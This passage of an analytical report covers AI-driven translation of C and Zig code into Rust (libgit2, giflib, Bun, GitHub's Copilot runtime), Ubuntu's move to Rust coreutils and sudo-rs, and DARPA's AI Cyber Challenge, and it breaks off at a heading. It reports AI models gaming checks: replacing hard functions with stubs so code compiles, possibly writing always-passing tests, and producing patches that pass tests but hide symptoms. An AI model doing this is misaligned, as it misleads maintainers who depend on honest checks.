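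Intel has tried translating a program of that size, the command-line example that comes with libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. IDEAS translated the program's 112,000 lines with Claude Opus 4.6, this time deliberately without using the tests. It translated about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each, for a total of around $2,500, or just over two cents a line. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code. The help command worked, but others, such as `git blame`, crashed immediately. In one place the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. The model had also left several file-handling functions as stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work.

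Repairing the translation took another $6.50 of AI use and eight hours of a person's time. The program then completed its benchmark script, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on a real repository. This suggests that fixing a translation can take little money and labor once someone knows it is broken, but it doesn't show whether the untested commands work.

To see whether AI could supply missing tests, Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write them for 68 of the small projects. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the code's branches (the alternative paths a program can take at each decision) and cost about $13 per project. They were as useful for guiding translation as the experts' tests. However, none of these projects had more than 3,500 lines, and a large library would first need to be split up sensibly.

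Over 11 weeks, using three AI subscriptions, Henriksson tried to translate about 40 bioinformatics and imaging packages that researchers use in practice, written in several languages, and got 35 of them ready for early adopters. This 88% success rate is similar to the TRACTOR scores but is based on a looser standard, since Henriksson still expects to find translation bugs in packages already in use.

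Simple prompts produced programs that lacked most of the original features. Even with better prompts, the agents reordered calculations, chose number types that overflowed, and called the wrong function when several were similar. Henriksson responded with tools that compare which functions call which, and each function's inputs and outputs. The agents then audited every file until it passed twice in a row. Tests on real data still revealed errors after that.

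### Google's giflib

Google's rewrite of giflib is the production case closest to what IFP has in mind, although the library has only about 3,000 lines. Engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils had Google's Gemini model translate it into Rust while keeping the original interface for C programs, according to a Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026). The engineers still had to correct the handling of pointers, particularly where the Rust code connects to C.

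They then checked that both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files into identical images, and fuzzed them for six days and 200 million iterations. This turned up two faults in the C version. One was a mishandled edge case in decompression. The other was an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced, which shows that find-and-patch can add new faults.

Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as CVE-2026-26740. Google was already running the Rust version by then, so the flaw didn't affect it. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists giflib as vulnerable in three releases and fixed only in versions under development. Google has published the Rust version as giflib-rs, but the company replaced only its own copy of the library, which is far easier than getting everyone else to switch.

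Google also removed the sandboxes it had used to isolate image decoding, which reduced the longest delays. This is a reasonable trade for speed, but it gives up a second layer of protection, and safe Rust is only as reliable as its compiler. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Claude recently found a seven-year-old compiler bug that let safe code read freed memory.

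### Bun

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of fixing memory errors one by one. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and the translation into Rust used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so the company had an interest in making the translation look successful. Still, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is unusually open about what went wrong.

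Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's common patterns in Rust. Agents then determined how long the memory behind each field of each data structure had to last. After a trial on three files, Sumner put up to 64 copies of Claude to work on all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the fixes. The reviewing copies worked in separate sessions so that they would not be biased toward the code. When the agents had finished writing, none of the code worked yet, and at one point it had about 16,000 compiler errors.

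Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself uses, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version. All 60,000 tests, which contain well over a million individual checks, passed before Sumner merged the new code into the main version, 11 days after starting. Few C libraries have tests that would run unchanged after a translation, and fewer still have so many. The AI bill was about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, which is six times what IFP's budget allows. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, suspects that this figure leaves out the cost of running the tests.

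By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the Zig version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, found that the Rust version behaved better in its tests than the last stable release, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. About 4% of the Rust code, or 27,000 lines, was inside unsafe blocks in July, partly because Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries.

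The 11 days also don't include the 14 weeks between the merge and the first stable release in Rust, which *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on August 20. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests (proposed changes) from Bun's AI agent on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later put the total number of open requests above 5,000. These counts suggest that the agent was proposing changes faster than anyone could decide on them. They don't show that the translation was bad, since the agent may also have been proposing fixes for old problems.

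### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's port was larger, at 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that GitHub wanted a faster runtime that other programs could embed. It wasn't a hardening project, as the old code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. The work took about three and a half months, $120,000 for AI, and roughly three weeks of engineer Stephen Toub's time.

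Bun changed languages all at once, whereas Toub replaced one component at a time in the live code. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration, and each gave users a limited amount of new code, which made faults easier to trace. The migration took 128 pull requests (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), so the average one contained over 6,000 lines of new Rust. Teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all of it, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

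Google, Bun and GitHub each controlled the version they were replacing and could decide when to switch. Bun and GitHub also had people who knew the old code well. An outside group that rewrites someone else's library can't ship 135 releases to users who haven't adopted the rewrite, and it may have nobody to ask about puzzling lines in the original code.

### A million lines per engineer per month

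Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, has set a more ambitious goal. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a job ad for Hunt's team that described plans to replace Microsoft's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." Hunt later described the work as a research project.

Bun's port beat that rate if measured only up to the merge. Measured up to the stable release, its rate was about 150,000 lines a month, compared with about 240,000 for GitHub's. In both cases one engineer directed most of the work, with a team's help. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a codebase of several million lines in months. A few engineers have now done roughly that for a well-tested program of under a million lines whose developers are still around. The criticism still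 holds for the older systems the paper discusses, which have few tests and whose developers have left.

Canonical is backing a much smaller project, a PhD at the University of Bristol that will concentrate on Ubuntu's security tools (Daws, 2026, *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation*). The goal is to translate a few hundred thousand lines in three years. That amount would be unremarkable now, so a better way to check the translated code would be the more useful result.

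### What the checks miss

Bun's regressions show how errors can get past even a very large test suite. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert(f())` always runs `f`, but Rust's `debug_assert!(f())` runs it only in debug builds, not in the release builds that users get. One of these lines updated a list of files as a side effect, so a feature that worked in debug builds broke for users.

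A test suite can also fail to run some of the code. Intel's AI-written tests missed about an eighth of the branches on average. No outside caller can reach some of those branches, but the tests would not catch a translation error in any of the others. Engineer's Codex argues that in any rewrite, the old program serves as the specification and agents miss its hidden behavior. For example, another program may depend on the order in which a library returns its results. Google's 30 million GIFs are a good check for such behavior because they sample real use, but most volunteer projects have nothing comparable.

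Differential testing also misses bugs that were already in the old program, because it treats that program as correct. If the C code fails to check a password, a faithful Rust version also fails to check it, and the comparison finds no difference. Bun's port from Zig to Rust copied an off-by-one error in a list of filenames. The port also introduced a new mistake, a temporary size limit that nobody had replaced with the real one. The limit made the old error reachable, and real projects began to run into it. Rust's range check then crashed the program, which is more secure than writing past the end of the list, as the Zig version would have done on Mac or Linux.

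AI can also pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model could write tests that always pass. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing difficult functions with stubs. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The instruction worked, but catching the problem took a person who was reading the output and knew the program well enough to be suspicious.

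That kind of knowledge is easy to lose in a translation. Sumner tried to preserve it by keeping the Rust so close to the Zig that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new. As a result, the Rust was less natural and contained more unsafe code, at least for a while. The approach also depends on having people who understood the old code. A neglected library may have none, so the first person to read the translation closely could be whoever has to fix an urgent flaw in it.

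## Memory-safe replacements for core tools in Ubuntu and Debian

Ubuntu provides the best evidence on what happens after a tool has been rewritten. In October 2025 it became the first major Linux distribution to make Rust versions of the core utilities and `sudo` its default. (A distribution bundles the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs and keeps them up to date.) People wrote most of the new code, so the switch can't show how well AI translates code. But most of the trouble came from users' scripts, security reviews and upkeep, which an AI-written tool would face too.

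### What the tools do

The core utilities are about a hundred small commands that nearly everything else on a Linux system relies on. `ls` lists files, `cp` copies them, `rm` deletes them, and `date` prints the current time or the time a file last changed. Most distributions use the versions that the GNU project wrote in C and has maintained for more than 30 years. `sudo` is an obvious target because it grants administrator rights. In 2021 the security firm Qualys reported a nearly ten-year-old memory-safety flaw in `sudo` that let any local user take over the machine.

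Scripts run these commands far more often than people do, and a script can depend on details that no manual mentions. A Russian news report, *Ubuntu 26.10 полностью переводит Coreutils на Rust и лицензию MIT после аудита* (2026), lists exit codes, error messages and the handling of permissions and links among these details. An exit code is a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. If a new `cp` reports success where the old one reported failure, a backup script may delete the original of a file it never copied, and nobody would notice until they needed the file.

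### Who wrote the replacements

The Rust core utilities come from uutils, a project Jordi Boggiano started in 2013, twelve years before Ubuntu switched to them. Volunteers have written much of the code, led in recent years by Sylvestre Ledru, a Mozilla engineer. uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.0.26 Release*, from 2024, lists 20 contributors to that version, 12 of them new, and includes a request for sponsorship.

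sudo-rs, the Rust version of `sudo`, took far less time. ISRG started and funded it through Prossimo, its memory-safety project, and engineers from two companies, Tweede golf and Ferrous Systems, brought out a first stable version in August 2023. The Trifecta Tech Foundation, a non-profit, has since taken over development. The job was smaller, because `sudo` is one program, and the team worked with Todd Miller, who has maintained the original for over thirty years. The developers also chose to leave out features that they considered outdated or that few people use, an approach Ubuntu calls "less is more."

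Canonical paid both projects to fill gaps before the switch. It sponsored uutils's support for other languages and for SELinux, which adds extra access controls. Its list for sudo-rs included support for old Linux kernels, because someone might run a new Ubuntu container on a machine with a six-year-old system. Canonical also gives the Trifecta Tech Foundation €40,000 a year (Rudra, 2026, *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete*). IFP budgets $200,000 a year for each Rust engineer, so this would fund about a quarter of one. Craig Newmark's $100,000 grant to ISRG, now in its fourth year, would fund half of one.

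### Measuring compatibility

The uutils developers run GNU's own test suite on their commands and treat any difference from GNU as a bug. They update the public results twice a day. The pass rate was 72.3% in 2024, according to Phoronix's *Rust-Based Coreutils 0.0.26 Increases Compatibility With GNU Coreutils*. It was about 85% in November 2025, a month after Ubuntu's switch, according to Linuxiac's *Rust Coreutils 0.4 Boosts GNU Compatibility to 85%*.

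In the latest results, version 0.10 of uutils coreutils passes 645 of 690 GNU compatibility tests, or 93.48%, according to Linuxiac's *Rust-Based uutils Coreutils 0.10 Reaches 93.5% GNU Compatibility*. Of the other 45 tests, 29 failed. In February 2026, version 0.6 passed 622 of 646, or 96.28%, according to Heise's *Rust Coreutils 0.6 reaches 96 percent GNU compatibility*. The newer version passes 23 more tests, but its pass rate is lower because the suite grew by 44 tests, as GNU keeps adding tests and uutils keeps adopting them. The Rust replacement will have to keep catching up for as long as GNU's tools are developed.

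A 93% pass rate also doesn't mean that 93% of scripts will work, because one test may check a rare option and another a command that every script uses. GNU's developers wrote their tests to catch mistakes that they had made or expected to make. People who write the same program from scratch in another language will make different mistakes, so the tests may miss them.

### The bug that stopped automatic updates

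Ubuntu 25.10 came out in October 2025 with sudo-rs as the default, and Ubuntu said at the time that uutils had "mostly replaced" the GNU tools. Canonical chose this release so that it could find problems before the next long-term support (LTS) release, 26.04. Ubuntu supports interim releases like 25.10 for only nine months, and many companies stay on the LTS releases, which come out every two years.

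Ubuntu 25.10 soon exposed a serious bug in the Rust version of `date`. Ubuntu regularly runs a script that checks when the last upgrade happened to decide whether it is time to install security updates. The script uses `date -r`, which should print the time a given file last changed. The new `date` accepted the `-r` option, but the developers had never connected it to any code, so the command printed the current time instead, as OSTechNix explains. *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* (Rainer-Harbach, 2025) reports that the script therefore always calculated that no time had passed since the last upgrade, and the upgrades never ran. If `date` had rejected the option, the script would at least have produced an error. It's FOSS's *Bug in Coreutils Rust Implementation Briefly Downed Ubuntu 25.10's Automatic Upgrade System* adds that the same bug stopped the daily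 backups of the user who first reported it.

Fixing `date` was easy, but the bug had broken automatic updates, so the affected machines couldn't install the fix on their own. Klode (2025), in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug*, replied that users would have to update by hand. Ubuntu then posted a notice with the command to run and warned that the bug affected cloud systems and containers as well as desktops and servers. A server whose owner missed the notice would have kept missing security fixes for all its software, leaving it less secure than before the switch to Rust coreutils.

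The other early regressions did less harm. UbuntuHandbook's *Ubuntu Announced How to Fix for 25.10 Automatic Updates* (2025) reports that the boot menu failed to find other operating systems on the same computer, that `who` didn't show who was logged in, and that `stty`, which controls terminal settings, broke some interactive programs. Comparing the output of the old and new versions of `date` for a single old file would have exposed the update bug. It is harder to know which of the thousands of combinations of commands and options to test, but Ubuntu's own scripts would have been a good place to start.

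### What the auditors found

Canonical had doubts about uutils even before users reported these problems. Ubuntu's security team has to review any package installed by default, and reviewers considering uutils for inclusion asked for missing package tests and fixes to a backlog of bugs. The internal team found enough serious concerns that Canonical also hired Zellic, an outside security firm.

Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* describes Zellic's two rounds of auditing. The first, from December 2025 to January 2026, covered the most security-sensitive commands and produced 73 findings. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists seven of these as critical, 11 as high, 29 as medium and 26 as low. The second round, in February and March, covered the remaining commands and added 40 findings, for a total of 113. Of these, 44 received CVE numbers, and they are the same 44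 advisories that contained no memory bugs.

At least eleven of the 44 are race conditions, in which a program checks or creates a file and then acts on it in a separate step. In between, another user of the same computer may be able to swap the file for something else. If an administrator is running the program, it could then change or reveal a file that the other user has no right to access. The usual defense is to combine the two steps, or to keep using the opened file instead of looking it up by name again. Rust's compiler doesn't help, because it checks how a program uses its own memory and can't control what other programs do to the disk.

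The rest are of various kinds, judging by the list in *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026). When `chmod` changed the permissions of multiple files, it reported success if the last change succeeded, even if earlier ones had failed. `comm`, which compares two files, silently corrupted text in older encodings. `rm` has a safeguard against deleting the entire system, but the Rust version checked only the path as the user typed it, so a link to the root directory bypassed the safeguard. GNU's version behaves correctly in most of these cases.

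The total of 44 makes uutils look worse than it is. Many of the flaws require an attacker who already has an account on the machine, so they matter on a shared server but hardly at all on a personal laptop. Some are barely security problems, such as a `cut` option that printed lines it should have left out. Comparing the two projects' CVE counts would also be unfair, because professionals have rarely been paid to examine the GNU tools this closely. Still, bringing back problems that the GNU tools had already solved is a real drawback of the rewrite. GNU's test suite was evidently a poor guide to security, since version 0.6 passed 96% of its tests in the same month that Zellic started finding the last 40 issues.

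Canonical reported in April that the "vast majority" of the issues had been resolved. Funk, who helps develop the GNU tools, checked a fully updated copy of Ubuntu 26.04 on May 1 and found three of them still unfixed, including a log file that other users could read. Funk acknowledges that this may be overestimating how much they matter. But Canonical hadn't said which issues remained, so administrators could not easily judge their importance themselves.

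### How sudo-rs compares with sudo

sudo-rs has had a quieter time. A month after it became the default, Ubuntu's *USN-7867-1* (2025) announced fixes for two flaws. One could display part of a password if the user stopped typing for too long, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64170* (2025) rates it low. The other, which Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) rates medium, could let someone skip a password check under certain settings. The developers planned to publish their fix on Friday, November 7, according to Johnsson, in *Update to address two moderate vulnerabilities*, and Ubuntu's notice appeared the following Monday.

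The original `sudo` had worse flaws around the same time. Ubuntu's *USN-7604-1* (2025) describes one in an option that confines a command to part of the file system. The flaw let a local user run anything as administrator. Ubuntu's *USN-8092-1* (2026) describes another in the code that sends email alerts. Neither was a memory-safety flaw, so Rust by itself wouldn't have prevented them. But sudo-rs doesn't support the file-system option, so it couldn't have had the first flaw. Two or three flaws in each program are too few to rank them, but they suggest that some of sudo-rs's safety comes from being smaller.

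Leaving out features annoys the people who use them. One administrator objected that sudo-rs can't load its rules from a central LDAP directory, a setup some large organizations use. A sudo-rs developer replied that other tools are better suited to distributing those rules. This is probably good advice, but these organizations would have to change their systems before they could switch. Developers of replacement libraries have less freedom to leave features out, because removing one function can stop other people's programs from compiling.

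### From 26.04 to 26.10

For the LTS release in April 2026, Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because the uutils versions had unresolved race conditions, and used uutils for the other commands. In July it tried the Rust `cp` again during development but withdrew it at once because it broke the building of live images, the copies of Ubuntu that people can start from a USB stick. The fixed `cp` returned on August 17. On October 15, Ubuntu (2026) announced that release 26.10 had completed the rollout.

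Users who prefer the GNU versions can install a package that restores them. An Ubuntu developer had argued against letting users choose separately for each command, because support staff would never know which version had caused a bug. Ubuntu 26.04 has a mixture anyway, but it is the same mixture for everyone. Ubuntu will support 26.10 only until July 2027 (Ubuntu, 2026), so organizations that move from one LTS release to the next will probably keep the three GNU commands until 2028.

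Canonical has extended the approach to other programs. Ubuntu 26.04 loads many images with glycin, a Rust library that also runs in a sandbox, so Ubuntu kept the second layer of protection that Google gave up with giflib. Next, Canonical plans to make ntpd-rs, which keeps the computer's clock accurate, the default in Ubuntu 27.04.

### Debian and older hardware

In Debian, the distribution on which Ubuntu is based, the main dispute was about APT, the program that downloads, checks and installs packages. On October 31, 2025, Julian Andres Klode, who maintains APT and also works on Ubuntu, told Debian's developers that APT would require Rust from May 2026 at the earliest. Klode wanted to use Rust in the code that unpacks archives and verifies signatures, which is a sensible place to begin because that code handles files from the internet. The project didn't vote on the change, and Debian normally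 leaves such choices to the package's maintainer.

The objections came mainly from volunteers who maintain unofficial versions of Debian, known as ports, for old processors that its official releases no longer support, such as the Motorola 68000 family and DEC's Alpha. Klode gave any port without a working Rust compiler six months to get one or shut down. Critics thought six months was far too short for a handful of volunteers, and some disliked that the decision was presented as already settled. Klode replied that retro computers shouldn't hold back the project as a whole. Rust already supported every processor in Debian's official releases.

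A similar argument took place on Ubuntu's forum over IBM's Power and mainframe processors, which banks and other large companies still use. One user pointed out that Rust's developers give their highest level of support only to x86 and Arm processors. A uutils developer replied that Firefox, which contains Rust code, had run on the IBM processors for years, and that Debian and Ubuntu had long built the Rust core utilities for them. So the hardware objection is weak for machines that businesses depend on, though strong for hobbyists' machines. It is more worrying for a small C library that manufacturers build into all kinds of devices, because any devices whose chips have no Rust compiler will keep the old code, and somebody will have to go on patching it.

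### Keeping two versions alive

Even on ordinary PCs, the old code doesn't go away quickly. The March 2026 fix for the original `sudo` covered Ubuntu 25.10, where sudo-rs was already the default, because Canonical still offers the original as a fallback. Canonical plans to keep offering it in 26.04 and probably for a few releases after that. It therefore has to maintain two versions of each tool for several years, and having fewer memory-safety flaws will reduce its work only later.

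The Rust tools also depend on more third-party code. One user counted 523 packages in the list of components that uutils uses and 409 in the bundle of outside code that Ubuntu ships with it. The list also includes uutils' own commands, which probably account for most of the difference. The GNU tools need only a few libraries. Each extra package is another place an attacker could insert malicious code, and Zellic's audit didn't cover how Ubuntu builds or packages the tools. Canonical has begun recording the components inside some of its Rust programs so it can tell when one has a known flaw. It has done this for sudo-rs but not yet for uutils, whose build process is unusual. A Canonical engineer confirmed that the records can't reveal unknown flaws.

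Licensing has caused the most anger. GNU publishes its tools under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. uutils uses the MIT license, which doesn't. One administrator threatened to move every machine to another distribution because companies could now take volunteers' work and give nothing back. Canonical had already told another user that the license was a consideration but didn't drive the decision. That may well be true, but the administrator was objecting to the license's effect, not Canonical's motives. Under the MIT license, a company could fix a security flaw in its own copy and keep the fix to itself. So far the two projects seem to be helping each other, as uutils' *Releases* describes tests and bug reports that its developers have sent to GNU.

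### Lessons for AI-written replacements

The license also explains some of the flaws. So that it can use the MIT license, uutils refuses contributions based on GNU's source code, and its developers have had to work from manuals, tests and observed behavior. GNU's C code contains small precautions added over decades, such as giving a file the right permissions when it is created, and the uutils developers weren't supposed to copy them. An AI model translating the C directly would probably keep many of these precautions, so I would expect its translation to have fewer race conditions.

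 The translation would almost certainly have to stay under the GPL, which would at least please the administrators who objected to MIT.

The `date` bug applies much more directly to AI translation, because the unconnected option was a stub like those that AI models left in Bun and in Intel's libgit2 translation. People wrote this one, and it still got past the project's tests and Canonical's review and reached users. An AI translation of a library with fewer tests and no attentive owner would be at least as exposed to this kind of bug.

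Ubuntu also had advantages that most projects lack. Canonical controls what its users get by default, so it could hold back three commands, try them again later and let users go back to the old tools. It had money for an audit and two willing teams to work with. The switch still took a year from the first release to the last command. IFP's proposed non-profit would have far more libraries to promote and couldn't change the defaults in any distribution.

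Faster translation does little to shorten that year, because most of it went on testing, auditing and fixing. AI could speed up some of this work, but Canonical is cautious about relying on it. In November 2026 the company put AI-driven security fixes in a separate, opt-in archive because human review and large-scale testing take longer than some customers want to wait, according to Ubuntu's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports*. A whole AI-written replacement for `cp` would presumably need more testing than a single fix.

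The largest difference between uutils and a translated library may be who is available to maintain the code. When Zellic reported its findings, uutils had developers who had written the commands and could fix most of the problems within a few months. Zellic supplied 30 of the fixes itself, and an AI agent could now supply fixes for a translated library, but someone would still have to know the library well enough to decide which ones to accept.

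## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested whether automated programs called cyber reasoning systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Experts hid flaws in copies of real open-source projects, and each team entered a system to find and patch flaws in them. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA gave each of them $2 million to improve its system over the following year (DARPA, 2024).

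*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the competition. This systematic study draws on the organizers' database, the finalists' code and discussions with every team. Some of its authors competed, including Taesoo Kim of the winning team, Team Atlanta. The other teams reviewed the passages about their own systems before publication.

### The rules of the final

Each system ran for about 143 hours with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. In a full scan, the system received a whole codebase and had 12 hours to search it, as a developer might before a release. In a delta scan, it received a codebase with a recent change and had six hours to find flaws in that change. The 48 scored tasks used 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects included curl, the network analyzer Wireshark and several healthcare programs.

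Experts wrote nearly all of the 63 scored flaws by hand. They based these on published flaws but did not copy them, because a language model might have seen the originals in training. The organizers also knew how many planted flaws the systems had missed, which nobody knows for real flaws. DARPA (2025) promised to keep the planted flaws out of the projects' public code and to report any real ones to the maintainers.

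| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw: an input that triggers it | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points awarded for proofs, patches and verdicts fell steadily over time, reaching half their initial value at the deadline. A patch submitted halfway through a task earned 4.5 points. A last-minute patch earned three points, which was still more than the fastest possible proof earned.

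The scoring also penalized errors. The organizers multiplied a team's points for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>, where *r* was the share of its submissions on that task that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. This lenient penalty left teams free to experiment, but in practice a maintainer who found that half of a tool's patches were wrong would probably stop reading them.

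A patch counted only if it stopped every proof of the flaw that any team or the organizers had produced, and if it passed the project's own tests. The organizers also checked patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

The search starts from a harness, a small program that feeds input to the code under test. The system runs fuzzers on the harness together with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as writing out of bounds. Random inputs rarely get far into code that parses a complicated file format, so most teams had a language model read the harness and write Python scripts that produce more plausible inputs.

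Five teams also had a model look for flaws directly. In most of these systems, the model picks out suspicious code and then tries to build an input that triggers the suspected flaw. If the input nearly works, the fuzzer can vary it until one version does. The fuzzer can also show the model which parts of the program no input has reached yet.

Once the system has a proof, a model works out the cause and writes a patch. Ordinary software rebuilds the program, runs the proof again and usually runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Before submitting, the system looks for duplicates, since dozens of crashes can come from one mistake and a single patch may fix them all.

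Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built a system called Atlantis that used as many independent methods as possible. Its bug-finding programs shared promising inputs with each other. It also had eight patching agents of different designs, and once one agent produced a patch that passed the checks, the others could stop.

Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, gave language models a smaller role in Buttercup. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where older tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed a cheaper model could handle a well-defined step. Separate agents diagnosed the flaw, wrote the patch and reviewed failed attempts.

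Theori, a company with staff in the US and South Korea, let the models direct much more of the work. Its system, RoboDuck, listed suspected flaws, ranked them by the model's confidence and sent agents to investigate. If it failed to trigger a flaw, it could still submit a patch after waiting at least 45 minutes. This can fix flaws that are obvious in the code but hard to trigger, though it risks changing code that had no flaw.

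| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Flaws proved | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Correct patches | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Share of patches that were correct | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| Cloud and model costs | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

### How many flaws the systems found and patched

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA has published two sets of percentages for these counts. Carney's award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give a total of 70 planted flaws, which means 77% were found and 61% patched. The organizers later corrected the total to 63, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%.

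The corrected announcement, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), also gives the wrong patch rate, 68% of the vulnerabilities the teams identified. The teams patched 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80%. The 68% is the share patched out of all planted vulnerabilities, including those that no system found.

The distinction affects the comparison with the semifinal a year earlier:

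| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Between the semifinal and the final, the systems became much better at finding flaws and somewhat better at patching the ones they found. Some of the improvement came from easier conditions. In the semifinal, a system got no credit for a patch unless that system had proved the flaw existed. The final dropped that rule, left out the Linux kernel and gave teams more time and money. The language models had also improved by then.

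DARPA counted 18 real flaws, 12 in Java and six in C, along with 11 patches, all for Java code. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Their list suggests that few of these flaws would have let an attacker take over a machine. In 14 cases, a Java program ran out of memory or stack space, which usually just stops it. Only two are buffer overflows, the kind of out-of-bounds error that proposed rewrites of C code are mainly meant to prevent.

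DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code seems to count a project again each time it appeared in a task. The 24 scored projects contain about 9.6 million lines in total, but Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines, appeared in seven tasks. The 9.6 million figure is the better basis for calculating cost per line.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running. The organizers released tasks in seven phases, and Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive in the early ones. The telemetry shows no activity from Buttercup after the third phase or from RoboDuck after the fourth. According to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Trail of Bits had rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch for the final, partly to make it more reliable.

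Smaller faults also hurt teams' results. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved the existence of 41 flaws, nearly as many as Team Atlanta, but a bug in its code for submitting patches left it with only three correct patches. Team Atlanta's system failed on every task involving Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place because its submissions were more accurate. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits had 220. Trail of Bits lost less than one point to penalties, while Theori lost 16, mostly because it had submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks.

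To see how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried some basic tools on them under laboratory conditions. An ordinary fuzzer, pointed at the right harnesses, found 30 of the 40 C flaws but only four of the 23 Java flaws, or 34 of the 63 in total. For patching, they gave the coding agent Claude Code a working proof of each flaw, and it correctly patched 33. They concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques like these would have finished in the top three.

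The competing systems still found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mainly because a language model can read code and work out what form its input must take. One flaw in curl, for instance, required a message in a particular structured format that random changes would almost never produce. But 15 of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system was given the lines that had changed. In those with planted flaws, the change was at most about 1,400 lines long. A system searching a neglected library for old flaws has no list of changed lines to narrow its search.

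### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The laboratory trial also found that automatic checks passed many incorrect patches. Claude Code produced patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests for 53 of the 63 flaws, but two reviewers who read the patches found correct ones for only 33. A simpler patching agent passed the automatic checks on 57 flaws, and the reviewers found correct patches for 31.

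Some of the bad patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, where a program could loop forever, an agent might add an arbitrary limit on repetitions. Others changed behavior that the tests didn't cover. One was supposed to stop a malicious archive from writing outside its folder, but it also rewrote the links inside harmless archives. Another removed a call that releases memory, so the program would use more and more of it.

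The trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now very old, but newer models have the same problem. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious real flaws in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behavior. They often blocked one way to reach the flaw but left another open. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws, so the results are weak evidence of how often routine patches fail.

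The better competition systems did reduce these errors. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits checked each patch against several different inputs that triggered the flaw, where possible. Shellphish, which finished fifth, fuzzed the patched program for another five minutes, and all 11 of its patches that counted were correct. The sample is small, and the strict filtering probably discarded some good patches, but five minutes of fuzzing matter little compared with a maintainer's time.

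### What a success cost

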